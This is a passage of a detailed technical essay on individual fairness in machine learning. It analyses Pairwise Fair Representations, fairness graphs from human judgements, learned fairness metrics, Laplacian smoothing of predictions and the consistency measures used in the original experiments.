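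Agreement among judges is of little use unless their judgements add to what the data already show. The academic recruiter adds knowledge of how often people in each field cite one another. Dorner and colleagues found that crowdworkers also add knowledge. When a comment addressed to "you boys" was changed to address "you Hindus", workers often said that the two versions did not deserve the same treatment, because the new one could sound mocking. A rule that swaps one group's name for another's would have counted them as equivalent.

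The SAT example is less clear-cut. If two white applicants both report 1380, an expert cannot tell from their files whether one of them scored 1300 at the first attempt. The expert's judgement corrects for an average difference between groups, so it may be wrong about either applicant. Knowing how many times each applicant took the test would help more than another opinion.

The information judges see also affects what their judgements can contribute. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) examines whether people who compare two individuals give more weight to a feature's total value or to its change over time. A file that contains only totals would hide steady improvement from the judge. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) outlines an experiment on whether to include race. Crowdworkers would judge whether very different risk scores for two similar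 defendants are fair, with different workers seeing different sets of features.

People's judgements about pairs can also reflect prejudice. To test this clearly, researchers need judgements they can check against the truth, such as judgements of age rather than of what someone deserves. Ahnert, Ferrara and Wagner (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking Recovery from Pairwise Comparisons*, used 250,249 comparisons in which crowdworkers had chosen the older of two faces. They corrected the age labels with actors' dates of birth and kept 2,403 pictures of women and 2,403 of men, with equal numbers at each age. Workers tended to see women as younger than men of the same age. Three standard methods for turning comparisons into a ranking then placed too many men among the oldest and made larger errors in ranking women.

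The bias in this experiment was small, and judging age is not the same as judging merit. But the result shows that collecting many comparisons does not remove an error that most judges share. It also supports Lahoti and colleagues' preference for rankings within groups, because judges who saw every woman as three years younger would still rank the women in the same order.

### How many answers are enough

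On artificial admissions data, Lahoti and colleagues found that PFR, given judgements on only 600 of 360,000 possible pairs (0.17%), produced results close to those from the full graph. Those judgements came from a pair of statistical models, so they were free of the fatigue and inconsistency that can affect human judges. On real data about neighbourhoods, PFR needed labels for 30% to 40% of the training set to come close to its best results.

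Human answers are noisy, so they carry less information. Dorner and colleagues collected 5,490 labelled pairs and trained a language model to predict which other pairs deserved equal treatment. At its best setting, the model correctly identified 87% of the pairs that did and 47% of those that did not. They also collected two more answers for each of 500 pairs that were likely to have wrong labels, and the majority answer differed from the original for 47% of them. A data owner with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between asking about more pairs and asking more people about each pair.

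Rothblum and Yona (2018) show in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning* that a model can treat all similar people in the training data similarly and still fail to do so in the population. A weaker guarantee, which allows exceptions for a small share of random pairs, does carry over to the population. Jung and colleagues prove a comparable result for judgements without a metric. With enough people and enough sampled pairs, the average violation in the sample is close to the average in the population. Neither result protects an applicant who belongs to one of the excepted pairs.

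### Learning a metric from limited questions

Another use for the answers is to reconstruct the metric that people could not state. Ilvento relies on two kinds of question. An easy one asks whether person a is closer to b or to c, and a hard one asks for the distance between two people. Her method keeps the hard questions to a minimum by choosing one person r as a reference and using

D_r(x, y) = |D(r, x) − D(r, y)|,

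where D is the true distance. If Bruno is 0.3 from Aisha and Clara is 0.7 from her, Bruno and Clara must be at least 0.4 apart. D_r can never exceed the true distance, so a model that satisfies Dwork and colleagues' condition for D_r also satisfies it for D.

The easy questions suffice to sort everyone by distance from r. The method then uses hard questions to get the distances at the two ends of the list, and keeps halving any stretch over which the distance changes by more than a tolerance α. For N people, this takes on the order of N log N easy questions and max(1/α, log N) hard ones. With 1,000 applicants and a tolerance of 0.05, that is roughly 10,000 easy questions and a few dozen hard ones, compared with 499,500 possible pairs.

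One reference person may not be enough. If Bruno and Clara were both 0.3 from Aisha, they could be identical or as much as 0.6 apart, but D_r would be zero and require the same treatment for both. Ilvento therefore combines several reference people and takes the largest distance that any of them implies. Her main results assume a single judge, or several who always agree, with no explicit biases and consistent answers. A relaxed version allows bounded errors and lets the judge call a comparison too close to decide. Dorner and colleagues think even N log N questions may be infeasible in practice.

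Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, need fewer guarantees from the judge but more from the metric. They assume that the squared distance between two people has the form

d = (x − y)ᵀ Σ (x − y),

where x and y are lists of features and Σ is a matrix of weights to learn. Their EXPLORE method uses yes-or-no answers about pairs and assumes that the chance of a yes is 2/(1 + e^d). The chance is 100% at d = 0, 54% at d = 1 and 9% at d = 3. Training finds the weights that make the observed answers most likely.

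Their other method, FACE, uses whole groups of comparable people. It finds the directions in which the members of each group differ most and removes those directions from the distance. If equally strong researchers differ mainly in their field's citation habits, FACE ignores that difference. FACE also removes relevant differences if they occur within a group, so Mukherjee and colleagues recommend FACE when the groups are accurate and EXPLORE when judges are less consistent. Both methods assume that people agree about fairness more often than they disagree.

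A learned metric applies to every pair, including people whom nobody has judged, but its fixed form can be too simple. Suppose the recruiter wanted the distance between Aisha and David to be zero, and likewise for Clara and Farah. Their citation counts differ by 6,600 and 1,100 respectively. If the only features are field and number of citations, the only weights that achieve this also make the distance between everyone else zero. Taking logarithms of the citation counts would solve the problem, since each machine learning researcher has 3.75 times the citations of the counterpart of the same rank, but someone has to choose that transformation. A fairness graph can record both edges without a formula, although a method that learns from the graph still has to fit them.

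*Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) also learns a metric from questions about three people. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which answers become less predictable as the options become more evenly matched. This is more realistic than requiring perfect consistency, but it still assumes that the answers reflect a single metric. Jung and colleagues do not assume this, and their framework also lets a judge say that one person should do at least as well as another. A distance cannot express that judgement because it is the same in both directions.

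### Chains of small differences

Equivalence classes are transitive: if Ana is in the same class as Ben, and Ben is in the same class as Cem, then Ana and Cem are in the same class. Similarity need not be transitive. Suppose four applicants have SAT scores of 1300, 1330, 1360 and 1390, and an expert considers a gap of 30 points negligible but a gap of 90 important. The expert would judge each pair of neighbours equally deserving, but not the pair at the ends. No set of classes can reproduce those judgements, because a single class joins the applicants at 1300 and 1390, while any division into classes separates at least one pair of neighbours.

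The quantile graph has boundaries too. It doesn't connect two applicants from different groups who fall just on either side of the cutoff for the top tenth, but it does connect the best person in one group's top tenth to the worst person in the other's. Narrower slices reduce the differences within each slice but create more boundaries.

A graph of separate pairwise answers can represent the expert's view of the four applicants, but its links also affect people who are connected only through others. Shah works out this effect for strict limits on scores. If linked people's scores may differ by at most 0.05, the scores of people three links apart can differ by at most 0.15. PFR penalises differences between linked people, so it favours smaller differences along the chain but sets no hard limit.

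Chains can also arise when a data owner combines judges. In one of Shah's examples, five people have scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and protected pairs may differ by at most 0.05. One standard protects the first and second person, and the third and fourth. Another protects the second and third, and the fourth and fifth. Either standard alone can be met without moving any score by more than 0.1. Together they link all five people, so the first and fifth scores can differ by at most 0.2, and one of them must move by at least 0.4.

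This matters if equal treatment is required whenever at least one judge asks for it, an option that Dorner and colleagues mention. That rule protects minority views, but it can also require equal treatment for people whom every judge would treat differently. A majority vote leaves out many of those constraints but overrules the dissenters. Jung and colleagues' method can instead leave some constraints unmet, within a total budget that weights each violation by how many judges support the constraint.

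### Equal rank and equal desert

The quantile graph depends on the assumption that people of equal rank in their own groups are equally deserving. Lahoti and colleagues call this an implicit anti-subordination assumption in their graph of criminal defendants, because it equates defendants of equal rank regardless of their true risk. The term refers to the aim of countering the historical subordination of one group to another.

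The assumption is easiest to defend if the groups have the same underlying ability and the recorded scores are distorted by the same amount for everyone in a group. Ahnert and colleagues call the belief in equal underlying ability the "We're All Equal" worldview. Suppose three applicants in each of two groups would score 1400, 1300 and 1200 on a first SAT attempt, but retakes raise everyone's score in the second group by 80 points, to 1480, 1380 and 1280. Linking applicants of equal rank across the groups pairs those with the same first-attempt score, without requiring an estimate of the 80-point gain.

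Ranking within groups corrects for a difference between groups, but not for differences in privilege within a group. Suppose only the weakest applicant in the second group retakes the test, raising their score from 1200 to 1350. This applicant now ranks above the one who scored 1300 without a retake, so the graph links the retaker to the first group's 1300 applicant. The second group's 1300 applicant drops to third and is linked to someone with 1200.

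A more basic objection is that the groups may differ in the outcome that matters. In the earlier admissions example, 30 of 100 protected applicants and 50 of 100 others would finish the degree. If a perfect judge ranked the finishers first in each group, the protected applicants ranked 31 to 50 would not finish, while the others with those ranks would. With narrow slices, the graph would still link them across the groups as equally deserving. A defender can reply that unequal schooling or money caused the difference and should not count against the applicants, but that is a claim about what people deserve, and the ranking is not evidence for or against it.

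The assumption also implies statistical parity, because a department that gives the same decision to everyone in matching slices accepts the same share of each group. The quantile graph still improves on parity in one way, because it rules out the sabotage that parity allows. The equivalence-class graph does not imply parity. If the recruiter hired everyone in the "strong" class, she would hire one of the three machine learning researchers and two of the three programming languages researchers.

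Linking people of equal rank can even harm the group that the graph is meant to help. Suppose a department is known for machine learning, so only unusually strong researchers in programming languages apply. The recruiter notices this and puts Farah in the same class as Bruno. But because Farah and Clara both came last in their fields, the quantile graph links Farah to Clara, whom the recruiter considers weak.

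Ahnert and colleagues could check the corresponding assumption because they knew the ages of the people in their photographs. The women were younger than the men on average, so the researchers balanced the ages before using any measure that assumed equal groups. Even after this balancing, Fairness-Aware PageRank, a method that gives both groups equal total weight, placed too many women among the oldest and was less accurate than methods that ignored gender. In simulations with a stronger bias, it had been the most accurate of the methods tested without further correction. Ahnert and colleagues attribute the difference to the weaker bias and sparser comparisons in the photographs. An owner who links equal ranks also risks overcorrecting, but has no equivalent of the known ages to check the result against.

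## How Pairwise Fair Representations are computed

PFR combines the fairness graph with the applicants' files to produce a matrix V. The application service multiplies each file by V to get the representation that departments receive. Finding V is a standard linear algebra problem with an exact solution, whereas LFR and iFair adjust their prototypes step by step.

### Two penalties

Lahoti and colleagues use two graphs of the same people. In the fairness graph, the weight W^F_ij is 1 for linked people and 0 for everyone else. The other graph comes from the files. It links two people if either is among the other's p nearest neighbours, ignoring protected attributes, and gives the edge the weight

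W^X_ij = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / t),

where the data owner chooses p and t. If t = 1, neighbours 0.5 apart have a weight of 0.78 and neighbours 2 apart have a weight of 0.02.

PFR then looks for representations z_i that minimise

(1 − γ) Σ_i,j W^X_ij ‖z_i − z_j‖² + γ Σ_i,j W^F_ij ‖z_i − z_j‖².

The first sum penalises separating neighbours in the data, which is meant to keep the representation useful. The second penalises separating people whom the judges linked. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two sums. iFair is designed to preserve every distance, but PFR is designed only to keep neighbours close, however far apart everyone else ends up. Lahoti and colleagues chose this looser aim because it leaves more freedom to keep linked people close.

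### From pairs to eigenvectors

Both sums have the same form, so we can write both compactly using a matrix called the graph Laplacian. A person's degree is the total weight of their edges. The Laplacian is L = Deg − W, where Deg is the matrix with the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Suppose Ana is linked to Ben and Ben to Cem, with weights of 1. The degrees are 1, 2 and 1, so the rows of L are (1, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 1). If the three people have the values f = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), then fᵀLf = 0.25. This equals 0.3² + 0.4², the sum of the squared differences across the two edges. The general rule is

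fᵀLf = ½ Σ_i,j W_ij (f_i − f_j)².

The equation follows from expanding the square on its right side. The f_i² and f_j² terms add up to each person's degree times their squared value, and the products f_i f_j give the term with W.

PFR assumes that each coordinate of a representation is a weighted sum of features, so z = Vᵀx. Each column of V holds the weights for one coordinate. If the columns of X are the files and those of Z are the representations, then Z = VᵀX. Adding fᵀLf over all coordinates gives the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ZLZᵀ, which equals VᵀXLXᵀV. Apart from a factor of 2, because the sums count each pair twice, the problem becomes

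minimise Tr(VᵀMV) subject to VᵀV = I, where M = X((1 − γ)L^X + γL^F)Xᵀ.

For a single coordinate, PFR finds a weight vector v of unit length that minimises the penalty vᵀMv. Setting the derivative of vᵀMv − λ(vᵀv − 1) to zero gives Mv = λv, so v must be an eigenvector of M, and its penalty is the eigenvalue λ. PFR therefore chooses the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. For q coordinates, it takes the q eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues.

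The algebra is older than PFR. In *Locality Preserving Projections*, He and Niyogi minimise the same kind of penalty for a single graph and point out that the graph could record any relation, such as how similar two pictures look to people. In *Trace Optimization and Eigenproblems in Dimension Reduction Methods*, Kokiopoulou, Chen and Saad (2009) describe a variant with the constraint VᵀV = I, called orthogonal locality preserving projections (OLPP). PFR is OLPP applied to a weighted mix of two graphs. Lahoti and colleagues added a graph whose edges record which people deserve equal treatment.

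Once the service has V, it can encode a new applicant by computing Vᵀx, without new judgements.

### Four applicants

Suppose four applicants each have an academic score and a supplementary score, which covers things money can improve, such as test results and essays. A and B belong to a privileged group, and C and D to a disadvantaged one. In the data, A and B are nearest neighbours, as are C and D. The judges consider the academic score decisive and link A with C and B with D. All edges have a weight of 1.

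An edge between two people adds their squared difference in each feature to the diagonal of M, multiplied by the weight. A and B differ by 1 in academic score, and so do C and D, which gives 2(1 − γ). A and C differ by 3 in supplementary score, and so do B and D, which gives (9 + 9)γ. No edge joins people who differ in both scores, so the other entries of M are zero:

M = diag(2(1 − γ), 18γ).

The eigenvectors are the two scores. A one-dimensional PFR keeps the score with the smaller entry, and the two entries are equal at γ = 0.1.

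| Applicant | Academic | Supplementary | z if γ < 0.1 | z if γ > 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (privileged) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| B (privileged) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| C (disadvantaged) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D (disadvantaged) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, PFR switches abruptly from one score to the other at 0.1. Below 0.1, it keeps the supplementary score, which separates the groups completely and makes the strong student A identical to the weak student B. Above 0.1, it keeps the academic score, which makes A identical to C and B identical to D, as the judges wanted.

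The effect of the judgements depends on the number of coordinates as well as on γ. With two coordinates, PFR keeps both scores whatever γ is, so the judgements have no effect. The constraint VᵀV = I allows PFR to rotate the data and drop directions, but not to shrink one direction relative to another. PFR can therefore bring A and C together only by dropping the supplementary score for everyone, including applicants whose test results reflect real ability.

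### What a given γ means

The switching point depends on the units of the features. If the supplementary gap between the groups is s instead of 3, the entries of M are 2(1 − γ) and 2s²γ, and PFR switches at

γ = 1 / (1 + s²).

Dividing the supplementary scores by 3 moves the switch from 0.1 to 0.5, and dividing them by 9 moves it to 0.9, even though the applicants and the judgements are unchanged. Giving every feature the same variance makes the units consistent, but it is still a decision about how much each feature counts.

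The balance between the two graphs also depends on how many edges each has. Suppose the data graph links each of 1,000 applicants to their 10 nearest neighbours. It then has between 5,000 and 10,000 edges, each with a weight of at most 1. Sorting the same applicants into ten equal classes produces 49,500 fairness edges with a weight of 1. At γ = 0.5, the fairness graph has at least about five times the total weight of the data graph. If the judges had compared only 200 pairs, the data graph would probably outweigh the fairness graph.

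Large classes also count for more than small ones. The sum of the squared distances between all pairs in a class of n people is n times the sum of their squared distances from the class average. The same deviation from the average therefore adds ten times as much to the pairwise sum in a class of 100 as in a class of ten. Dividing the weight of each edge by the size of the class would correct this.

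### How everyone can land on one point

Suppose each file also contains a feature that equals 5 for everyone, such as a code for the application round. Linked people never differ on it, so its eigenvalue is zero, which is the lowest possible because the penalty is a sum of squares. A one-dimensional PFR therefore keeps this feature and gives everyone the representation 5, which makes linked people identical but also removes any difference between the strongest and weakest applicants.

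Deleting constant columns isn't enough, because weighted sums of the remaining columns can also be constant. Programmers often use one-hot encoding, which replaces a category with one column of zeros and ones per value. If every applicant attended either a state or a private school, each has a 1 in exactly one of two columns, so giving both columns a weight of 0.71 produces 0.71 for everyone. In the data that Lahoti and colleagues used for criminal defendants, 420 of the 429 features were one-hot columns. Using more coordinates than there are constant directions prevents a total collapse, but the constant coordinates are wasted.

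Nearly constant directions cause a similar problem. Suppose the extra feature is 0.01 for A and 0 for everyone else. Its entry in M is 0.0001, while the academic score's entry is 0.8 at γ = 0.6. PFR then gives nearly all the weight to the extra feature and puts all four applicants within 0.01 of one another.

On real data, OLPP places points very close together. When Kokiopoulou and colleagues used it to reduce images of the handwritten digits 5, 8 and 9 from 649 features to two coordinates, the first coordinate in their plot ran only from about 0.3705 to 0.375 and the second from 0.054 to 0.0575. They also show that if the graph links every point to every other, minimising the penalty without the constraint used in locality preserving projections selects the directions in which the data vary least. This is the opposite of principal component analysis (PCA), the standard method for summarising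 data in a few coordinates, which selects the directions of greatest variation.

The defendants' data have many such directions. Lahoti and colleagues found that 117 dimensions could reproduce the 429 features with an error of at most 1%, so the data barely vary in the other 312 directions. PFR's objective, as written, favours those directions. A later classifier can still use the small differences along them by applying large weights, but the result is then sensitive to noise and to any limit on the size of those weights.

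### Constraining the representation or the projection

Lahoti and colleagues added a constraint to prevent everyone from being mapped to the same point. During the derivation, the constraint changes from ZᵀZ = I, which concerns the representations, to VᵀV = I, which concerns the feature weights. They don't explain the change, and Lahoti's dissertation, *Operationalizing Fairness for Responsible Machine Learning* (2021), repeats the change.

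The original constraint, ZᵀZ = I, must contain a mistake. With q coordinates and n people, ZᵀZ is an n × n matrix of rank at most q, so it can't be the identity if q is smaller than n. The intended constraint is presumably ZZᵀ = I. For one coordinate, this requires the squares of everyone's values to add up to 1. VᵀV = I instead requires the squares of the feature weights to add up to 1, which is possible even if the resulting values hardly differ between people.

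Locality preserving projections, He and Niyogi's method, constrain the representation. They require

vᵀX Deg Xᵀv = 1,

which fixes the sum of everyone's squared values, weighted by degree. Minimising the penalty under this constraint amounts to minimising the penalty divided by that sum. A direction in which people barely differ then gains no advantage, because both numbers are small.

In the example, everyone has a degree of (1 − γ) + γ = 1. Subtracting each feature's average gives centred academic scores of ±0.5 and supplementary scores of ±1.5, with sums of squares of 1 and 9. The ratios are 2(1 − γ) for the academic score and 18γ/9 = 2γ for the supplementary score, so the method switches between them at γ = 0.5, whatever the units. The feature that is 0.01 for A has a ratio of 1.33, so at γ = 0.6 the method selects the academic score over it, because the academic score's ratio is lower,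 at 0.8.

Centring is essential because, without it, a feature that equals 5 for everyone still comes first. Its penalty is zero and its sum of squares is positive, so its ratio is zero. Several related methods that Kokiopoulou and colleagues describe discard the eigenvector with eigenvalue zero for this reason.

Constraining V so that VᵀV = I ensures that the projection never puts two people further apart than their files are, which suits the aim of treating similar people similarly. Constraining Z instead can magnify a tiny difference. It also requires an invertible matrix, which one-hot columns prevent unless the owner removes the redundant directions. Kokiopoulou and colleagues found that OLPP worked well for recognising faces, using many more than two coordinates. An owner who keeps PFR's constraint could first use PCA to remove the directions in which people hardly differ.

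### Nothing pushes people apart

Both of PFR's penalties make people's representations more similar. If judges decide that A deserves admission and B does not, the fairness graph has no edge between them, just as if nobody had compared them. At γ = 0.05, PFR gives A and B the same representation, with no penalty for ignoring that judgement. At γ = 0.5 it separates them, but only because the academic score is the direction with the smallest penalty.

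The constraint on the representation would help separate classes. Kokiopoulou and colleagues prove that locality preserving projections are equivalent to linear discriminant analysis when the graph links members of the same class and weights each edge by one over the class size. Linear discriminant analysis minimises the share of the total spread that lies within classes, which increases the share that lies between them. The result would apply to PFR if it used that constraint, γ = 1 and a suitably weighted equivalence-class graph. It would not help with isolated yes-or-no answers, because these do not divide people into classes.

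The fairness penalty doesn't protect people without edges. In the hiring example, Clara had no edges, so her representation could change without affecting the penalty. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026), which uses a Laplacian penalty as a baseline, treats isolated people as a gap in the graph's coverage and doesn't count them as fairly treated.

### What happens to group membership

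PFR has no term that hides the protected attribute. In the four-applicant example, the representation reveals nothing about the group once γ exceeds 0.1, because both groups have the values 1 and 0. This happens only because the judges' edges connect applicants across groups. If the judges had linked A with B and C with D instead, M would be diag(2, 0) for every γ, and PFR would keep the supplementary score, which reveals the group.

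According to Lahoti, LFR and iFair try to obscure protected information, while PFR tries to reconcile the different features of people who are similarly qualified. *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning* (2023) seeks a representation that is independent of the demographic attribute. If the owner wants people with good outcomes to have the same chance of acceptance in each group, that method uses only those people to find the projection. PFR needs outcomes or a list of groups only if the owner uses them to build the graph, but it does not aim to conceal group membership.

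Giving PFR the group as a feature can help it match the judges' assessments of who is similar. In the SAT example, where retakes add 80 points to every score in one group, the fairness graph links a 1300 in the other group to a 1380 in the group with retakes. If scores are in hundreds and the group with retakes is coded 1 and the other 0, PFR can use a direction proportional to score − 0.8 × group, which gives both applicants the same value. Without the group, PFR would have to ignore the score to give them the same value. If PFR uses the group, the service needs to know each new applicant's group, as it does for LFR.

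### The untested kernel version

A weighted sum of features can't represent a judgement that depends on a combination, such as a rule that test scores matter less for applicants who paid for tutoring. Lahoti and colleagues describe a kernel version of PFR for such cases. It replaces each file x with a longer list of features φ(x), which might include products of the original ones, and writes each direction as v = Σ_i α_i φ(x_i). The computer never needs to list φ(x). It needs only a kernel function k(x_i, x_j), which gives the inner product of two such lists. If K is the matrix of these values for all pairs of people in the training data, the problem becomes

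K((1 − γ)L^X + γL^F)Kα = λα.

A new applicant's coordinate is Σ_i α_i k(x_i, x), so the service still needs no new judgements. But it has to keep the training files, or something equivalent, to compute the kernel.

Lahoti and colleagues left testing this version to future work, and the dissertation omits it. The printed equation changes the constraint again, limiting the length of α instead of the length of v. Requiring v to have length 1 means αᵀKα = 1, which would put λKα on the right-hand side. He and Niyogi have λK Deg Kα there because they constrain the representation.

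He and Niyogi also show that if K is invertible, their kernel method reduces to Ly = λ Deg y, where y holds the coordinates of the people in the training data. The files then affect these coordinates only through the graph. With He and Niyogi's constraint and γ = 1, a kernel version of PFR could put every member of a class on one point, however different their files. New applicants would be placed according to their resemblance to people in the training data, and perfect agreement with the judges on the training data would not guarantee sensible results for them.

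The closest evidence comes from the kernel version of OLPP. Kokiopoulou and colleagues call its improvement over the linear version striking on the digits 5, 8 and 9. But when they tried four digits from the same dataset, the results were poor for almost any kernel setting.

### Smoothing predictions instead

Petersen, Yurochkin and colleagues (2021), in *Post-processing for Individual Fairness*, apply the Laplacian penalty to a model's outputs. If ŷ is the list of original predictions, they look for new predictions f that minimise

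‖f − ŷ‖² + λ fᵀLf.

The first term keeps the new predictions near the original ones, and the second brings the predictions for linked people closer together. The constant λ sets the strength of the smoothing. The solution is f = (I + λL)⁻¹ŷ.

Suppose a model gives A a score of 0.9 and C a score of 0.5, and they are linked only to each other. With λ = 1, the gap shrinks by a factor of three, so A's score becomes 0.77 and C's becomes 0.63. Their average stays at 0.7. Someone without links keeps their original score. The first term therefore prevents the collapse that PFR needs a constraint to prevent. But a cut-off of 0.7 would still accept A and reject C.

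New applicants are harder to handle than in PFR. Petersen and colleagues leave everyone else's score unchanged and set the newcomer's to

(ŷ + λ Σ_j W_j f_j) / (1 + λ Σ_j W_j),

where W_j is the weight of the newcomer's link to person j. A newcomer with a score of 0.4 and links to both A and C would move to (0.4 + 0.77 + 0.63) / 3 = 0.6. Someone has to supply those links, either through new judgements or through a metric that covers new people.

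The smoothing method also works on one model at a time, so each department would have to smooth its own predictions. This suits a department with a large model that it can't afford to retrain.

Petersen and colleagues compared smoothing with enforcing Dwork and colleagues' condition on every pair. The task was to classify 663 words as positive or negative while giving similar scores to 94 personal names. In one comparison, accuracy was 95% with smoothing and 89.4% with the strict condition. Almost all of smoothing's violations of the strict limits involved words that were far apart under the metric, and none involved a pair of names. This pattern fits their theorem, which shows that under smoothness conditions and with enough data, the Laplacian penalty limits how fast predictions change between very similar people but does not constrain distant pairs.

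They then smoothed the outputs of BERT, a language model, on two larger tasks: predicting people's occupations from their biographies and detecting toxic comments. Consistency here is the share of predictions that stayed the same after a change of gender, or after any of 50 changes of identity word.

| Task | Method | Balanced accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | Original model | 84.6% | 94.2% |
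| | Smoothed | 83.0% | 98.6% |
| Toxic comments | Original model | 80.9% | 61.4% |
| | Smoothed | 80.3% | 83.5% |

The gain on toxic comments is large for a loss of 0.6 percentage points in accuracy. However, the test favoured smoothing because the pool of predictions contained both the original texts and their altered copies. The method received no information about which texts were copies, but the metric could link a text to its copies and average their scores. A department would not normally have such copies unless it generated them.

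The choice of Laplacian can affect who benefits. Petersen and colleagues show that the ordinary version, L = Deg − W, penalises differences more heavily where the data are dense, so people with unusual data may get less protection. A normalised version removes this effect. On the names task, the ordinary version produced more uniform scores overall, while the normalised one left a smaller gap between names typical of white and African-American people. The difference was negligible on the two larger tasks.

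### Computing cost

Lahoti and colleagues say that solving PFR's eigenvector problem takes time proportional to the cube of the number of people. This overstates the time for the linear version, because M has one row per feature. Their data has 8,803 defendants and 429 features, so the cube of the number of people is about 682 billion, while the cube of the number of features is about 79 million. The kernel version does need a matrix with one row per person. Kokiopoulou and colleagues point out this difference for the whole family of methods.

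Finding nearest neighbours may take longer than solving the linear problem. A simple search over all 8,803 defendants compares 38.7 million pairs, each on hundreds of features. A graph of classes takes less computation, because the owner can compute its penalty from each class's average and spread without listing the edges. *iFlipper* (2022), which introduces a method that changes training labels to make similar people's labels agree, reports that PFR learns representations much faster than iFair. It also notes that PFR, unlike LFR and iFair, accepts an arbitrary table of who is similar to whom.

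Smoothing predictions is fast for small groups and slow for large ones. On one processor core, Petersen and colleagues smoothed the 757 words and names in 0.02 seconds, while enforcing the strict condition took 422 seconds. The exact solution takes time proportional to the cube of the number of people, so for larger groups they updated a few predictions at a time. This took 76 minutes for 78,686 biographies and about 3.4 hours for 235,842 comments. PFR does most of its computation before anyone applies, and encoding a new applicant then takes 4,290 multiplications with 429 features and ten coordinates.

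## What the PFR experiments show

Lahoti and colleagues tested PFR on data about artificial applicants, US neighbourhoods and criminal defendants. In each test, they trained a logistic regression on the representations and measured AUC, group fairness and consistency on new data. Consistency is one minus the average difference in outcome between people counted as similar. Consistency scores need careful interpretation because a useless model that gives everyone the same outcome would score perfectly.

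### Consistency and its blind spot

The nearest-neighbour form compares each person with the k people whose files are closest to theirs, ignoring protected attributes. If ŷ_i is the prediction for person i and there are n people, *iFair* defines consistency as

1 − (1/nk) Σ_i Σ_j |ŷ_i − ŷ_j|,

where j runs over the k nearest neighbours of i. The measure comes from Zemel and colleagues, and a footnote in *iFair* mentions correcting "a minor bug" in their formula without describing it. An old page of AIF360's documentation probably shows what the bug was. It credits the 2013 paper with the formula

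1 − (1/nk) Σ_i |ŷ_i − Σ_j ŷ_j|,

which subtracts the sum of the neighbours' predictions. With five neighbours, a department that rejects everyone scores 1, but one that accepts everyone scores 1 − |1 − 5|/5 = 0.2.

A later version of the AIF360 page replaces the sum with an average, and Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026), in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, use the same form. It gives the same result as iFair's formula for yes-or-no decisions, but it can hide differences between scores. If an applicant scores 0.5 and her two neighbours score 0.2 and 0.8, she matches their average exactly, although she differs from each of them by 0.3. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues keep the measure because it is simple, but they cite a warning from Waller and colleagues that averaging can obscure unfairness to individuals and that the result depends on the choice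 of distance. The result also depends on whether the measure uses decisions or scores. In many of the COMPAS runs in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, there was almost no correlation between individuals' inconsistency values under the two versions.

Lahoti and colleagues use a form that works with any graph:

1 − Σ_i,j W_ij |ŷ_i − ŷ_j| / Σ_i,j W_ij.

Consistency measures agreement between people with similar files when it uses the data graph's weights, and between people whom the judges linked when it uses the fairness graph's weights. Suppose that in the hiring example the department hires only Aisha and David. The equivalence-class graph has four edges, and two of them, Aisha–Elif and David–Elif, link people who got different decisions, so consistency is 0.5. The quantile graph pairs Aisha with David, Bruno with Elif and Clara with Farah. Both people in each pair get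 the same decision, so consistency is 1.

A model that gives everyone the same answer has a consistency of 1 on every graph, and merely favouring one answer also raises the score. If a department accepts a share r of applicants at random, its expected consistency is 1 − 2r(1 − r), which is 0.5 if it accepts half of them and 0.82 if it accepts nine in ten.

Lahoti and colleagues ran into this problem. On the artificial data with all 203 features, LFR had the highest consistency on the fairness graph and appeared to do well on group fairness, but only because the classifier trained on its representation accepted almost everyone. Its AUC was about 0.55, barely better than guessing. Lahoti and colleagues reasonably dismissed this run as degenerate, but they could do so only because they had also measured AUC.

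### Data and rival methods

| Dataset | Records | Features | Positive outcomes (protected / others) | Source of the edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial applicants | 1,000 | 203 | 48% / 51% | Two statistical models |
| Crime and Communities | 1,993 | 142 | 86% / 35% | Residents' ratings |
| COMPAS | 8,803 | 429 | 55% / 41% | A commercial risk score |

Of the two real datasets, only the neighbourhood data has edges that come from human judgements, in this case residents' ratings of places, although Lahoti and colleagues describe the edges in both datasets this way. None of the tests used people's judgements of whether two individuals were equally deserving, which is the kind of judgement that motivated PFR.

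The experiments compared PFR with four baselines, which were the original data without the protected attribute, iFair, LFR, and Hardt and colleagues' method, which adjusts a finished model's decisions to equalise error rates. Lahoti and colleagues chose each method's settings by cross-validation and averaged the results over ten runs. They also gave the baselines the information behind the fairness graph as extra features. For the artificial applicants, these features were each person's row of the graph as a list of zeros and ones. For neighbourhoods, the extra feature was the star rating, and for defendants it was their rank within their racial group.

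This extra information was meant as an advantage, but it may have been a handicap because it exists only for the training data. A model can learn to rely on a feature that is missing when it is applied to new people. In the smallest version of the artificial data, the rows of the graph add 600 features to the original three, with only 600 training records. In the neighbourhood data, Lahoti and colleagues coded a missing rating as −1, which a linear model treats as worse than one star. If the model has learned that poorly rated areas tend to be violent, and every new area has a rating of −1, it will overestimate violence everywhere.

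A stronger baseline would add the fairness graph's penalty directly to the logistic regression's training loss. Like PFR, it would need the edges only during training. The experiments show that PFR's graph embedding works better than adding the judgements as features, but without that comparison they cannot support Lahoti and colleagues' suggestion that the embedding is the best way to use the judgements.

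### Artificial applicants

The first test simulates graduate admissions. Each applicant has an academic score and a supplementary score, which have a correlation of 0.3. The unprotected group's supplementary scores are one standard deviation higher on average, to represent coaching and retakes that do not improve anyone's ability to finish the degree. A protected applicant can finish if the two scores total at least 0, and an unprotected applicant if they total at least 1. The larger version of the data adds 100 features that correlate strongly with each score. There are 600 training records and 400 test records.

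To build the fairness graph, Lahoti and colleagues sampled 5,538 pairs of applicants and compared each pair using an "oracle" made up of two logistic regressions, one for each group. They linked a pair if the two applicants' predicted probabilities fell in the same quantile.

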